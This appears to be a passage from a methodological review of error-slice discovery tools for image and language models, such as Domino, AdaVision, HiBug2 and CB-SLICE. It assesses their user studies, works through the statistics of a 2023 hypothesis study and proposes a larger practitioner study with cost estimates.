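When a model writes a description such as "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", people no longer have to work out for themselves what 20 photos of brooms have in common. Some of Barlow's users got stuck at that step, and students often disagreed at it. People still have to decide whether the classifier has trouble with such photos, and what to do if it does. Somebody also needs to gather a validation sample, because the model may have written the description after seeing only a few photos.

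### Domino's captions against topics that people had refined

Gao and colleagues compared captions for Domino's slices with the 30 AdaVision topics that they also used to repair the classifier ViT-H/14. Both sets had five groups for each of six ImageNet categories: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. The researchers searched LAION-5B for each description and labelled the first 50 new images that fitted it. As in the user study, they counted a failure only if the classifier named an object that wasn't in the image.

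They captioned Domino's slices in two ways. In the first, the language model BERT filled the gaps in phrases like "a photo of banana and ...", and Domino picked the phrase that CLIP placed closest to the slice. In the second, the captioning model OFA described every image in the slice, and the researchers kept the caption closest to the slice's average. They also repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, an older classifier. Domino searched for that classifier's weaknesses separately, while the AdaVision topics stayed the same. These were the average failure rates:

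| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic search, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino with BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino with OFA captions | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.47% | 56.93% |

On ViT-H/14, the AdaVision topics had more than three times the failure rate of either set of captions. They also worked well for finding failures in ResNet-50, which nobody had tested in the AdaVision sessions. Some of them, such as "toy banana" and "sandal ornament in a tree", probably describe images that are hard for most classifiers.

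The averages leave out captions that made no sense ("A photo of skiing at sandal") or didn't mention the right object ("three oranges and an apple on a white background", for a slice of lemon images). Across both classifiers, these made up 61.6% of the BERT captions and 33.3% of the OFA captions. Such captions waste little of a developer's time because they are obviously useless, but leaving them out makes the comparison uneven. For ViT-H/14, only about 11 BERT captions remained, none of them about sandals, compared with 30 AdaVision topics covering all six categories.

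AdaVision also had advantages over Domino. Its testers had searched LAION-5B, which also supplied the new test images, while Domino used only ImageNet. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, so a third of the topics came from somebody who knew the tool very well. The other four categories had one participant each.

Domino had very few images to work with. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, and ViT-H/14 misclassified about six of them. Domino sorted the 50 images into 25 clusters, an average of two images each, and returned five as slices. With the default settings, the slices contained no errors, so the researchers increased the weight on errors from 10 to 40. No captioner could reliably identify a general weakness from so few images. The result is good evidence against using Domino on small validation sets for strong classifiers, but weaker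 evidence against machine-written descriptions in general.

Gao and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that people write better descriptions than models do. GPT-3 suggested topics to AdaVision's testers, so a model may have written some of the descriptions that did better. The testers' main advantage was probably that they could try a topic on new images and revise it, while Domino's captions were fixed. Gao and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving testers the Domino captions as starting points. Nobody in the experiment had to use the captions to make a decision.

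### Is a 10% failure rate high?

The caption "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" shows how hard it is to judge a description even after somebody has tested it. The caption is clear and matching images are easy to find, but ViT-H/14 failed on 10% of them, a rate Gao and colleagues consider low.

The classifier's 11.47% failure rate on ImageNet makes this result look more ordinary than it is, because ImageNet counts more answers as failures than the test of new images did. If a photo shows a broom and a bucket, and the label is "broom", ImageNet counts the answer "bucket" as wrong, while the test of new images would have counted it as right. Under that stricter definition of failure, the ImageNet rate would be lower.

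The 10% failure rate looks high next to the generic searches, where the classifier failed on only 1.33% of images, or about four in 300. Those images also came from LAION-5B, and the researchers used the same definition of failure. By this comparison, images of seated women with brooms are more than seven times as likely to cause a failure. But generic searches tend to return easy photos, so the comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The 10% also represents only five failures in 50 images, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

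The gap is less than nine points even against the generic images, so the hypothesis would fail Johnson and colleagues' 20-point test. A developer who cares about smaller weaknesses would need a better comparison, such as photos of women standing with a broom. If the classifier also failed on 10% of those, the chair would not be the cause. The AdaVision topic "photo of a person holding a boxy broom" is more useful because the broom's shape is a plausible cause of the error.

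BERT dates from 2018 and OFA from 2022, so a newer model would be unlikely to produce nonsensical phrases like "skiing at a sandal". But more fluent captions aren't necessarily more accurate. OFA produced about half as many useless captions as BERT, yet on ViT-H/14 its remaining captions had a slightly lower failure rate.

### Thousands of descriptions made from tags

HiBug2's descriptions are combinations of tags, such as "object color: white, object pose: sitting". To choose the attributes, GPT compares pairs of images and lists how they differ. It also lists features that could make one class look like another. Each slice includes every image with the given tags, even those the classifier got right, so the reported accuracy isn't based on errors alone.

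This process can find failures that a person might not think of. Chen and colleagues initially thought that an attribute for man-made objects might be irrelevant to recognising bears, but BLIP, a public image-text model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something like a zoo's iron fence. A developer can test this by comparing the model's results on pictures of black bears with and without fences.

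GPT can also assign the wrong tags. Chen and colleagues argue that a few mistakes hardly change a slice's average accuracy. This is true for large slices, but HiBug2 accepts slices of ten images. Two wrongly tagged images can change the accuracy of such a slice by 20 points, which is the whole margin for calling it an error slice. The mistakes may not be random either. If GPT tags black bears as brown in dark photos, and the classifier is also less accurate on those photos, the slice "brown" will look like a weakness even if colour doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

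A bigger problem for a human reader is the number of descriptions. For one detector of cars and pedestrians, HiBug2 found 4,808 error slices. Reading them at one per minute would take 80 hours. Most of them probably aren't separate problems. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a bear classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Images | Before | After |
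|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Performance on related slices improved slightly even without training on them, and Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs. A developer would need a much shorter list with one entry per underlying problem. The four practitioners who preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor weren't asked to reduce thousands of slices to such a list.

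### Hypotheses from general knowledge

*GH-ESD* describes a method that writes full hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". This is more precise than the tags "bicycle" and "occluded", which would also fit a bicycle behind a tree. On a benchmark for object detectors, the method produced 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. About 74% of the hypotheses matched one of the benchmark's known error groups, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

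Most of the good hypotheses seem to come from general knowledge. A language model produces the first set by reading a short description of the task and listing reasons a detector might fail, without seeing any images or errors. A second set comes from captions of images in the dataset. On average, 62% of the top ten examples for each known group belonged to that group when only the first set was used, compared with 21% for only the second set and 73% for both.

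HiBug2 similarly has GPT predict which groups a model will do poorly on, without any information about that model. The bear classifier's accuracy on these groups was 18.4% lower than its overall accuracy. These predictions work like the list of capabilities in CheckList, which helped people find more than twice as many bugs. A newcomer could benefit a lot from such a list, but an expert may learn less, because people who build detectors already know that partly hidden bicycles are hard to detect.

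General knowledge is probably most useful where different models fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices for four object detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. For three image classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. A language model trained on text about detectors can therefore make good predictions about a new one, but it's less likely to predict the particular weakness of a classifier.

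The benchmark in *GH-ESD* also makes false hypotheses unusually easy to avoid. Three experienced researchers looked at the errors of several detectors and defined 21 groups. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to these groups and to 21 others for a different task. The team then replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for everything outside the groups. As in benchmarks with planted errors, this leaves few other mistakes that could combine into a misleading slice.

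This may even lead the method to reject true hypotheses. For example, it rejected the hypothesis that detectors have trouble with very distant cars, because errors didn't rise consistently as cars fitted that description better. If distant cars weren't among the 21 groups, the researchers had already removed the errors that could have confirmed the hypothesis.

The check can also support a false hypothesis. It sorts examples by how well they fit the hypothesis, measures the trend in errors within many small windows, and keeps only the steepest upward trend. Errors may rise in one of these windows by chance. A stricter version, which corrects for testing many hypotheses, did about equally well on the benchmark. The stricter version is a better choice for developers, since their own detectors will have plenty of unrelated errors.

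### Explanations from inside the model

Konforti and colleagues developed CB-SLICE to avoid outside models. It takes its explanations from concepts, such as a bird's size, that a network predicts before it predicts the class. It changes one concept at a time and measures how much the class prediction changes. It then clusters the misclassified images by the concepts with the largest effects and lists a few keywords for each cluster.

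In one cluster, the network had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds. Water in the photos doesn't fully explain these errors, because the network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. CB-SLICE's keywords suggested that it had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds, so this mistake could easily have changed the network's answer. A developer who knew only about the water would have missed this second possible cause.

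The keywords can also suggest which repair to try. If the network gets a concept wrong, it may need more varied examples of that concept. If it gets all the concepts right and still predicts the wrong class, the combination may be rare in the training data. Konforti and colleagues found this with blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces.

However, CB-SLICE chooses as keywords the concepts that, if changed, would move an image to a different cluster, rather than those that would correct the prediction. These are often the same, but a concept can define a cluster without causing its errors. The clusters also contain only misclassified images, so the keywords can't show how often the network gets similar images right.

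In tests by Konforti and colleagues, CB-SLICE usually recovered known error groups better than the other methods did. For clusters that matched no known group, they could only compare the explanations by example. Domino's keywords for one cluster of misclassified women included "man". This example shows that an outside model can give a misleading explanation, but not that developers reach better conclusions by reading CB-SLICE's keywords.

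### Results for software are not results for people

In many of these evaluations, no person reads the descriptions. *GH-ESD* used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a description matched a known error group. The same model had written the method's hypotheses, so it may have matched them more readily than HiBug2's lists of tags. Even an impartial AI judge could only establish that two descriptions mean the same thing, not that a developer would know what to do with them.

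Software can also act on descriptions. Chen and colleagues used the tags of the worst slices to choose extra training images automatically, and compared the results with random images and with HiBug, the earlier version of the tool. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own measure:

| Extra training images | Classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
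| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Chosen with HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Chosen with HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 came first in all three tasks. In classification, random images produced more than half of HiBug2's improvement, and its lead over them was five or six images in a test set of 250. The result for object detection is more convincing because random images barely helped.

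*GH-ESD* reports a larger gain from a similar experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people, and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. But the weighted version also used five times the learning rate (which controls how much a model changes with each training step), and this could explain some or all of the difference.

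We can't tell from these experiments whether the descriptions help people, because retraining can work even if the description is wrong about the cause. If the model fails on dark photos but the slice is called "brown bears", training on the slice may still help, but a developer who reads the description might collect photos of brown bears in bright sunlight.

There is less evidence about people who receive a model's description of a failure, and some of it is discouraging. In Park and colleagues' study of a shopping assistant, students accepted nearly all the failures that an AI detector reported, although the researchers counted far fewer. The students had reasons to accept the reports, since they had been asked to find failures and had only 12 minutes. But they could at least read the conversation that each report described. Someone who reads that an object detector fails on partly hidden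 bicycles can't check the claim without seeing images of other bicycles.

A tool could show this evidence next to the description. The interactive version of the method in *GH-ESD* lets users choose which hypotheses to test, then plots the model's accuracy against how well the images fit each one. If accuracy doesn't change with fit, the user has a reason to doubt the description, even if it sounds convincing. But the paper's experiments evaluate the automatic version, so they don't show whether seeing the plot changes users' minds.

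## How much can studies of this kind prove?

A company that wants to rely on one of these tools needs evidence that working practitioners reach correct conclusions with it. Most user studies provide half of this evidence at best, because the researchers either recruited practitioners or checked the conclusions. In *CLEAR* (2025), for example, a language model judges another model's answers and lists recurring problems, and 12 people rated how useful they found the tool. These are the main studies:

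| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main outcome | Claims about groups checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (Errudite) | 10 experts: 4 graduate students, 6 from industry | None | Findings, confidence | By the participants themselves |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (CheckList) | 18 from industry and academia | No help | Bugs, as rated by participants | No |
| Singla and colleagues (Barlow) | 14 practitioners at Microsoft | None | Descriptions, planned actions, ratings | No |
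| Cabrera and colleagues (Deblinder) | 8 PhD candidates, 2 developers | None | Hypotheses with evidence | By the participants, on supplied images |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners | Predictions only | Rating for deployment | No, but the flaw was planted |
| Ribeiro and Lundberg (AdaTest) | 10 from industry and academia | CheckList | Failures per minute | No |
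| Ribeiro and Lundberg (AdaTest) | 24 without a technical background | Writing statements by hand | Failures per minute | No |
| Gao and colleagues (AdaVision) | 40 from universities and companies | Plain image search | Failures, bugs | Later, for 30 topics |
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 computer science students | Random errors | Correct hypotheses | Yes |
| Rastogi and colleagues (AdaTest++) | 6 from a technology company | None | Failures, topics | No |
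| Sivaraman and colleagues (Divisi) | 13 data scientists | None | How people choose groups | No |
| Chen and colleagues (HiBug2) | 4 practitioners | HiBug | Preference | No |
| *VISLIX* | 6 industry experts | None | Ratings, comments | No |
| *CLEAR* | 12, mostly application developers | None | Ratings | No |
| Park and colleagues | 71 students | No assistance | Failures | No |

Only Johnson and colleagues tested participants' hypotheses one by one on matching examples, and all their participants were students. The AdaVision study comes closest to checking what practitioners found, because some participants worked in industry and Gao and colleagues later tested 30 topics on new images. But only four of the 40 participants had contributed any of those topics.

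It's hard to predict how practitioners would have done in the students' place. Anyone can recognise a giraffe behind a fence, so experience probably matters little for describing such photos, though it may matter more for deciding which patterns to trust. Johnson and colleagues also point out that people who know a subject well, such as doctors or content moderators, may interpret slices differently.

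Several of the studies with practitioners have no comparison group. In the *CLEAR* questionnaire, people compared the tool with their memory of how they currently work. The HiBug2 study did include another tool, and all four participants preferred HiBug2, but four people choosing between two tools at random would all agree one time in eight.

### The hypotheses nobody could test

Johnson and colleagues' study provides the best evidence on correctness, so its statistics deserve a closer look. The researchers couldn't test 44 of the 180 hypotheses (60 per source), and depending on how many of those 44 were correct, the results could look quite different:

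| Source | Correct among those tested | Untested | Share correct if all untested were wrong | Share correct if all untested were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18 of 51 | 9 | 30% | 45% |
| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 | 19 | 33% | 65% |
| Domino | 32 of 44 | 16 | 53% | 80% |

These reconstructed counts fit the published percentages better than the counts in the paper's appendix (51, 44 and 43 tested hypotheses), which add up to 138 instead of 136. For example, 21 correct hypotheses out of 44 for PlaneSpot would be 48% and 22 would be 50%, but the paper reports 49%.

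In the worst case, Domino is still ahead of random errors, but its lead shrinks to 8 points. A difference of that size between two groups of 60 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Depending on the missing hypotheses, PlaneSpot could be well ahead of random errors or behind them.

The worst case for Domino is unlikely, because it requires all 16 of its untested hypotheses to be wrong and all nine untested hypotheses from random errors to be right. If only three of those nine were right, about the same rate as among the tested ones, Domino would lead by 18 points even if all 16 of its own were wrong (p = 0.04, if the hypotheses are independent).

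### Three readers for every slice

The hypotheses aren't independent, because three students described each slice and each student wrote 12 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues analyzed the 180 hypotheses as if each came from a different person describing a different slice.

If a slice shows a real weakness clearly, all three readers will probably get it right. If it is misleading, all three may get it wrong. Three readings of the same slice therefore contain less information than readings of three different slices. The usual formula for the effective number of observations is

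$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of hypotheses, $m$ the number of readers per slice and $\rho$ the correlation between two readers' results. A correlation of 0 means that one reader's success tells us nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. With three readers and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 2, so 60 hypotheses are worth only 30.

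Johnson and colleagues don't report this correlation, but 0.5 is a plausible guess. For the algorithms' slices, 48 of 120 pairs of descriptions were equivalent, and equivalent descriptions should get the same result. If the results for all other pairs were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.4. The actual correlation is probably somewhat higher, because those other pairs also describe the same photos.

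Domino's tested hypotheses were correct 37 percentage points more often than those from random errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 56 points if all the hypotheses are independent. If they are not, and the effective sample is half as large, the interval widens to about 11 to 64 points. We can still be fairly confident that Domino beat random errors in this study, but much less sure by how much.

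The researchers would have needed more slices, since adding students wouldn't have helped much. With nine students per slice instead of three, the 180 hypotheses per source would carry only as much information as 36 independent ones. Even with unlimited students, 20 slices could never provide more information than 40 independent hypotheses.

Having 12 hypotheses from each student is less of a problem. Everyone saw four slices from each source, so a careful student would raise the results for Domino, PlaneSpot and random errors alike. Differences between students therefore mostly cancel out, unless some students were especially good at reading one algorithm's slices.

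A statistical model could account for both slices and students. It would estimate the probability $P_{ps}$ that participant $p$ writes a correct hypothesis about slice $s$:

$$\log \frac{P_{ps}}{1-P_{ps}} = \beta_{\text{source}(s)} + \gamma_{\text{object}(s)} + u_p + v_s$$

$\beta$ is the effect of the source, such as Domino, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the object, such as giraffes. The term $u_p$ is how much better or worse participant $p$ does than average, and $v_s$ is the same for slice $s$. The model estimates how much these two terms vary and widens the confidence intervals accordingly.

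This would also help researchers plan the next study. They should add more slices if slices vary much more than people, and recruit more people if people vary more. But with only 15 students and 20 slices per source, the estimates of this variation would be rough.

All 180 hypotheses are about a single trained model, and no analysis can make up for that. Domino might do worse than PlaneSpot on another model, and more slices from the same ResNet-18 would not reveal this.

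### How many hypotheses would be enough?

PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over random errors wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points worse than random errors to 34 points better, and even that range assumes the hypotheses are independent.

Suppose the true rates really are 35% and 49%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, which is called 80% power. With the usual significance level of 0.05, the number of independent hypotheses they need per source is approximately

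$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.477}{0.0196} \approx 190$$

Johnson and colleagues compared 51 hypotheses with 41, which gave them about a 28% chance of detecting the difference. If dependence between hypotheses halves the effective sample, the chance drops to about 16%. Even if the hypotheses were independent, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 29 points or more.

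With three readers per slice and a correlation of 0.5, a study would need 380 testable hypotheses per source to match 190 independent ones. If a quarter can't be tested, as in the original study, participants would have to write about 500 per source. That takes 125 people if each person reads four slices per source. With only one reader per slice, 63 people and 250 slices per source would be enough, but the researchers couldn't study how often people disagree about a slice, which was one of Johnson and colleagues' main questions.

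Small studies can detect large effects, as the AdaTest study did with ten experts. In that study, Ribeiro and Lundberg calculated error bars by resampling whole participants, which accounts for the correlation between one person's results. The bars cover the middle 80% of the resampled results, so they are narrower than the usual 95% intervals would be.

### What the tools had to beat

A larger sample doesn't help if the comparison is too easy. Someone who looks at random errors can't search for similar photos or see the model's successes, but developers can do both with ordinary software. The students' results therefore don't show that Domino is better than a simple search.

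In the studies of adaptive testing, the tools had a smaller advantage when the baseline gave people more help. The advantage was about tenfold over writing statements by hand, fivefold over CheckList's templates and nearly twofold over a plain image search. The tasks and participants also differed, so the baselines may not explain the whole pattern, but it is still a good reason to distrust large advantages over weak baselines.

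Participants' opinions can't replace a comparison with a strong baseline. In a survey, 84.6% of AdaVision users said they could not have found their bugs with the error analysis tools they had access to. But they hadn't tried to find the same bugs with those tools, and 16 of the 40 participants found at least one bug with the plain search.

Comparing results from different studies doesn't work well either. Rastogi and colleagues also compare AdaTest++ with CheckList, whose users they report found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute, but the CheckList users had a simpler task. AdaTest++ may be better than this comparison suggests, or its users may have tested a weaker model.

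### Short sessions, unfamiliar data and old models

The sessions in these studies were much shorter than a real project can be. Sivaraman and colleagues asked participants how many subgroup analysis projects lasting more than a month they had worked on, then gave them 15 minutes for the first task. The experts in the AdaTest study had eight minutes per task, and the Barlow sessions lasted an hour, including the introduction.

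Short sessions can make a tool look worse or better than it would in longer use. A complicated tool looks worse if people spend most of the session learning it. A tool that quickly finds obvious failures looks better than it would after a week, when a developer has already dealt with those and needs to find less obvious ones. None of these studies followed people long enough to measure either effect.

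Participants also worked mostly with data they didn't know, such as airline surveys or photos of everyday objects. Developers who know their data may recognise at once that a slice contains photos from a broken camera. They may also have information that makes a tool less necessary, such as the time and place of every photo.

Two of Ribeiro and Lundberg's case studies avoid this problem. One involved the team whose model detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team thought they had fixed certain errors, but the model still treated sentences like "John will wait for the decision" as tasks. An outsider could have found the same error, but wouldn't have known that an earlier repair had failed.

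The other team was in charge of a model that matches text with videos. Several external reviews had already looked for problems, but one short session with AdaTest revealed new ones, including gender bias. The team then set out to develop such tests for all its production models. This is better evidence that practitioners value the tool than a high survey rating would be, because the team put its own time into it. But neither team searched for as long with another tool, so we don't know what they would have found without AdaTest.

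The models and tools are also getting old. The students looked at errors by a small ResNet-18, using slices from two algorithms published in 2022. Newer methods, such as CB-SLICE and the one in *GH-ESD*, may produce better slices, but nobody has tested whether people form correct hypotheses with either. Domino's 73% may therefore be too low for current tools, or too high if newer models make subtler mistakes.

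The settings also affect the results. Konforti and colleagues note that the quality of the slices depends strongly on how many there are, yet people often choose that number by rule of thumb. Johnson and colleagues used the default settings. A practitioner who adjusted them might have got better results, or might have spent hours on it without any improvement.

### When developers evaluate their own tools

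The people who built a tool usually design the study that evaluates it. They choose the task, the baseline and the definition of success, and they know which choices make their tool look good. In the experiment comparing AdaVision's adaptive search with a plain search, one of the researchers also labelled all the images.

The results may still be right. Johnson and colleagues reported that Domino did better than their own method, PlaneSpot. Other researchers could easily copy the study's blind labelling of the validation photos.

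Participants may also want to please the researchers, especially if both work for the same company. The 14 practitioners who tried Barlow worked at Microsoft, as did four of its five developers. The private survey probably made it easier to criticise the tool, but someone who has just spent an hour discussing it with its developers may still be reluctant to call it useless.

### A stronger study

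A better study would test whether slices help working practitioners more than a good search tool does. It could include 40 people, each with a model they work on and a labelled dataset they know. Before anyone starts, an independent research team would set aside part of each dataset for validation.

The team would then divide each model's classes into two similar halves. The practitioner would have a search tool for both halves but slices for only one. The tool would let them search by description, filter by any recorded feature, and see the model's successes as well as its errors. The team would randomly choose which half gets the slices and which comes first. The practitioner would spend four hours on each half, including any time spent learning the tool and choosing settings. Because the search tool is the same for both halves, any difference should come from the slices.

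Practitioners could submit up to five hypotheses per session, or none if they found nothing convincing. For each hypothesis, they would estimate the model's accuracy on the group and rate their confidence. Their answers would show whether a tool makes people overconfident.

The researchers would publish their rules before the first session, including the threshold for a correct hypothesis, how to search for matching examples, and how to treat groups too rare to test. Fixing the rules in advance matters because different validation methods gave very different shares of correct hypotheses in the 2023 study. The researchers would also have to decide whether a weakness means a fixed gap, such as 20 points, or a steady rise in errors, as in *GH-ESD*.

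People who don't know which session a hypothesis came from would then collect about 100 examples that match it from the held-out data, without seeing the model's predictions. With 100 randomly chosen examples, the measured accuracy would usually be within 10 points of the true value, compared with about 25 points for 15 examples. SemSlicer, the tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, could help find the examples, but people would still need to check them.

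Finally, the study would measure what happens when practitioners act on their findings. Each practitioner would choose one hypothesis per session and specify 500 new training examples to address it. The researchers would retrain one copy of the model on these examples and another on 500 random examples from the same classes, then compare both copies on the weak group and on everything else.

Some practitioners can't retrain their model, for example because another company owns it. Researchers could instead ask them to decide whether to release the model, restrict its use or delay the launch, and then ask again after showing them the validation results. If many people changed their minds, acting on unchecked hypotheses would have led them to worse decisions.

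### What it would cost

A study of 40 practitioners could detect a fairly large benefit. If 50% of hypotheses were correct with the search tool alone and 70% were correct when slices were added, the study would need about 90 independent hypotheses per condition. With five hypotheses per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, that becomes about 160 hypotheses, or 33 people. The other seven people would allow for dropouts and for participants who submit fewer hypotheses. To detect a difference as small as the one between PlaneSpot and random errors, the study would need about 70 people.

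Paying the participants would be relatively cheap. Rastogi and colleagues gave each practitioner a $50 voucher for an hour of their time. At that rate, 40 people working ten hours each, including preparation, would cost $20,000. Experienced engineers may want more, and their employers would lose more than a day of their work.

Labelling would take longer. If everyone submitted ten hypotheses, the researchers would have 400 to validate. If half of the examples they checked matched, they would need to check 80,000 to find 100 matches per hypothesis. At ten seconds per example, that is about 220 hours, or 440 if two people label everything. Rare groups would take far longer. Without a good search, finding 100 examples of a group that makes up 1% of the data means looking through about 10,000.

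Two repairs per practitioner, with a comparison model for each, would also require 80,000 labelled training examples and 160 retrained models. Training each model three times to average out random variation, as Ribeiro and Lundberg did in their repair experiments, would bring the total to 480 training runs. This is manageable for small image classifiers but not for large language models, where the study would have to rely on decisions instead of repairs.

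Such a study would face obstacles besides money. Companies may refuse to share their data or let researchers publish their models' failures, and those that agree may be unusually careful about testing. The models would also differ so much that some practitioners might find no weaknesses in either session. By the time the results came out, developers might have moved on to newer tools.

A cheaper version could use a public dataset and leave out the repairs, but it should keep the practitioners, the search tool as a baseline and the independent validation samples. It would show whether slices lead practitioners to more correct hypotheses than the search tool does, but not whether their products improve.
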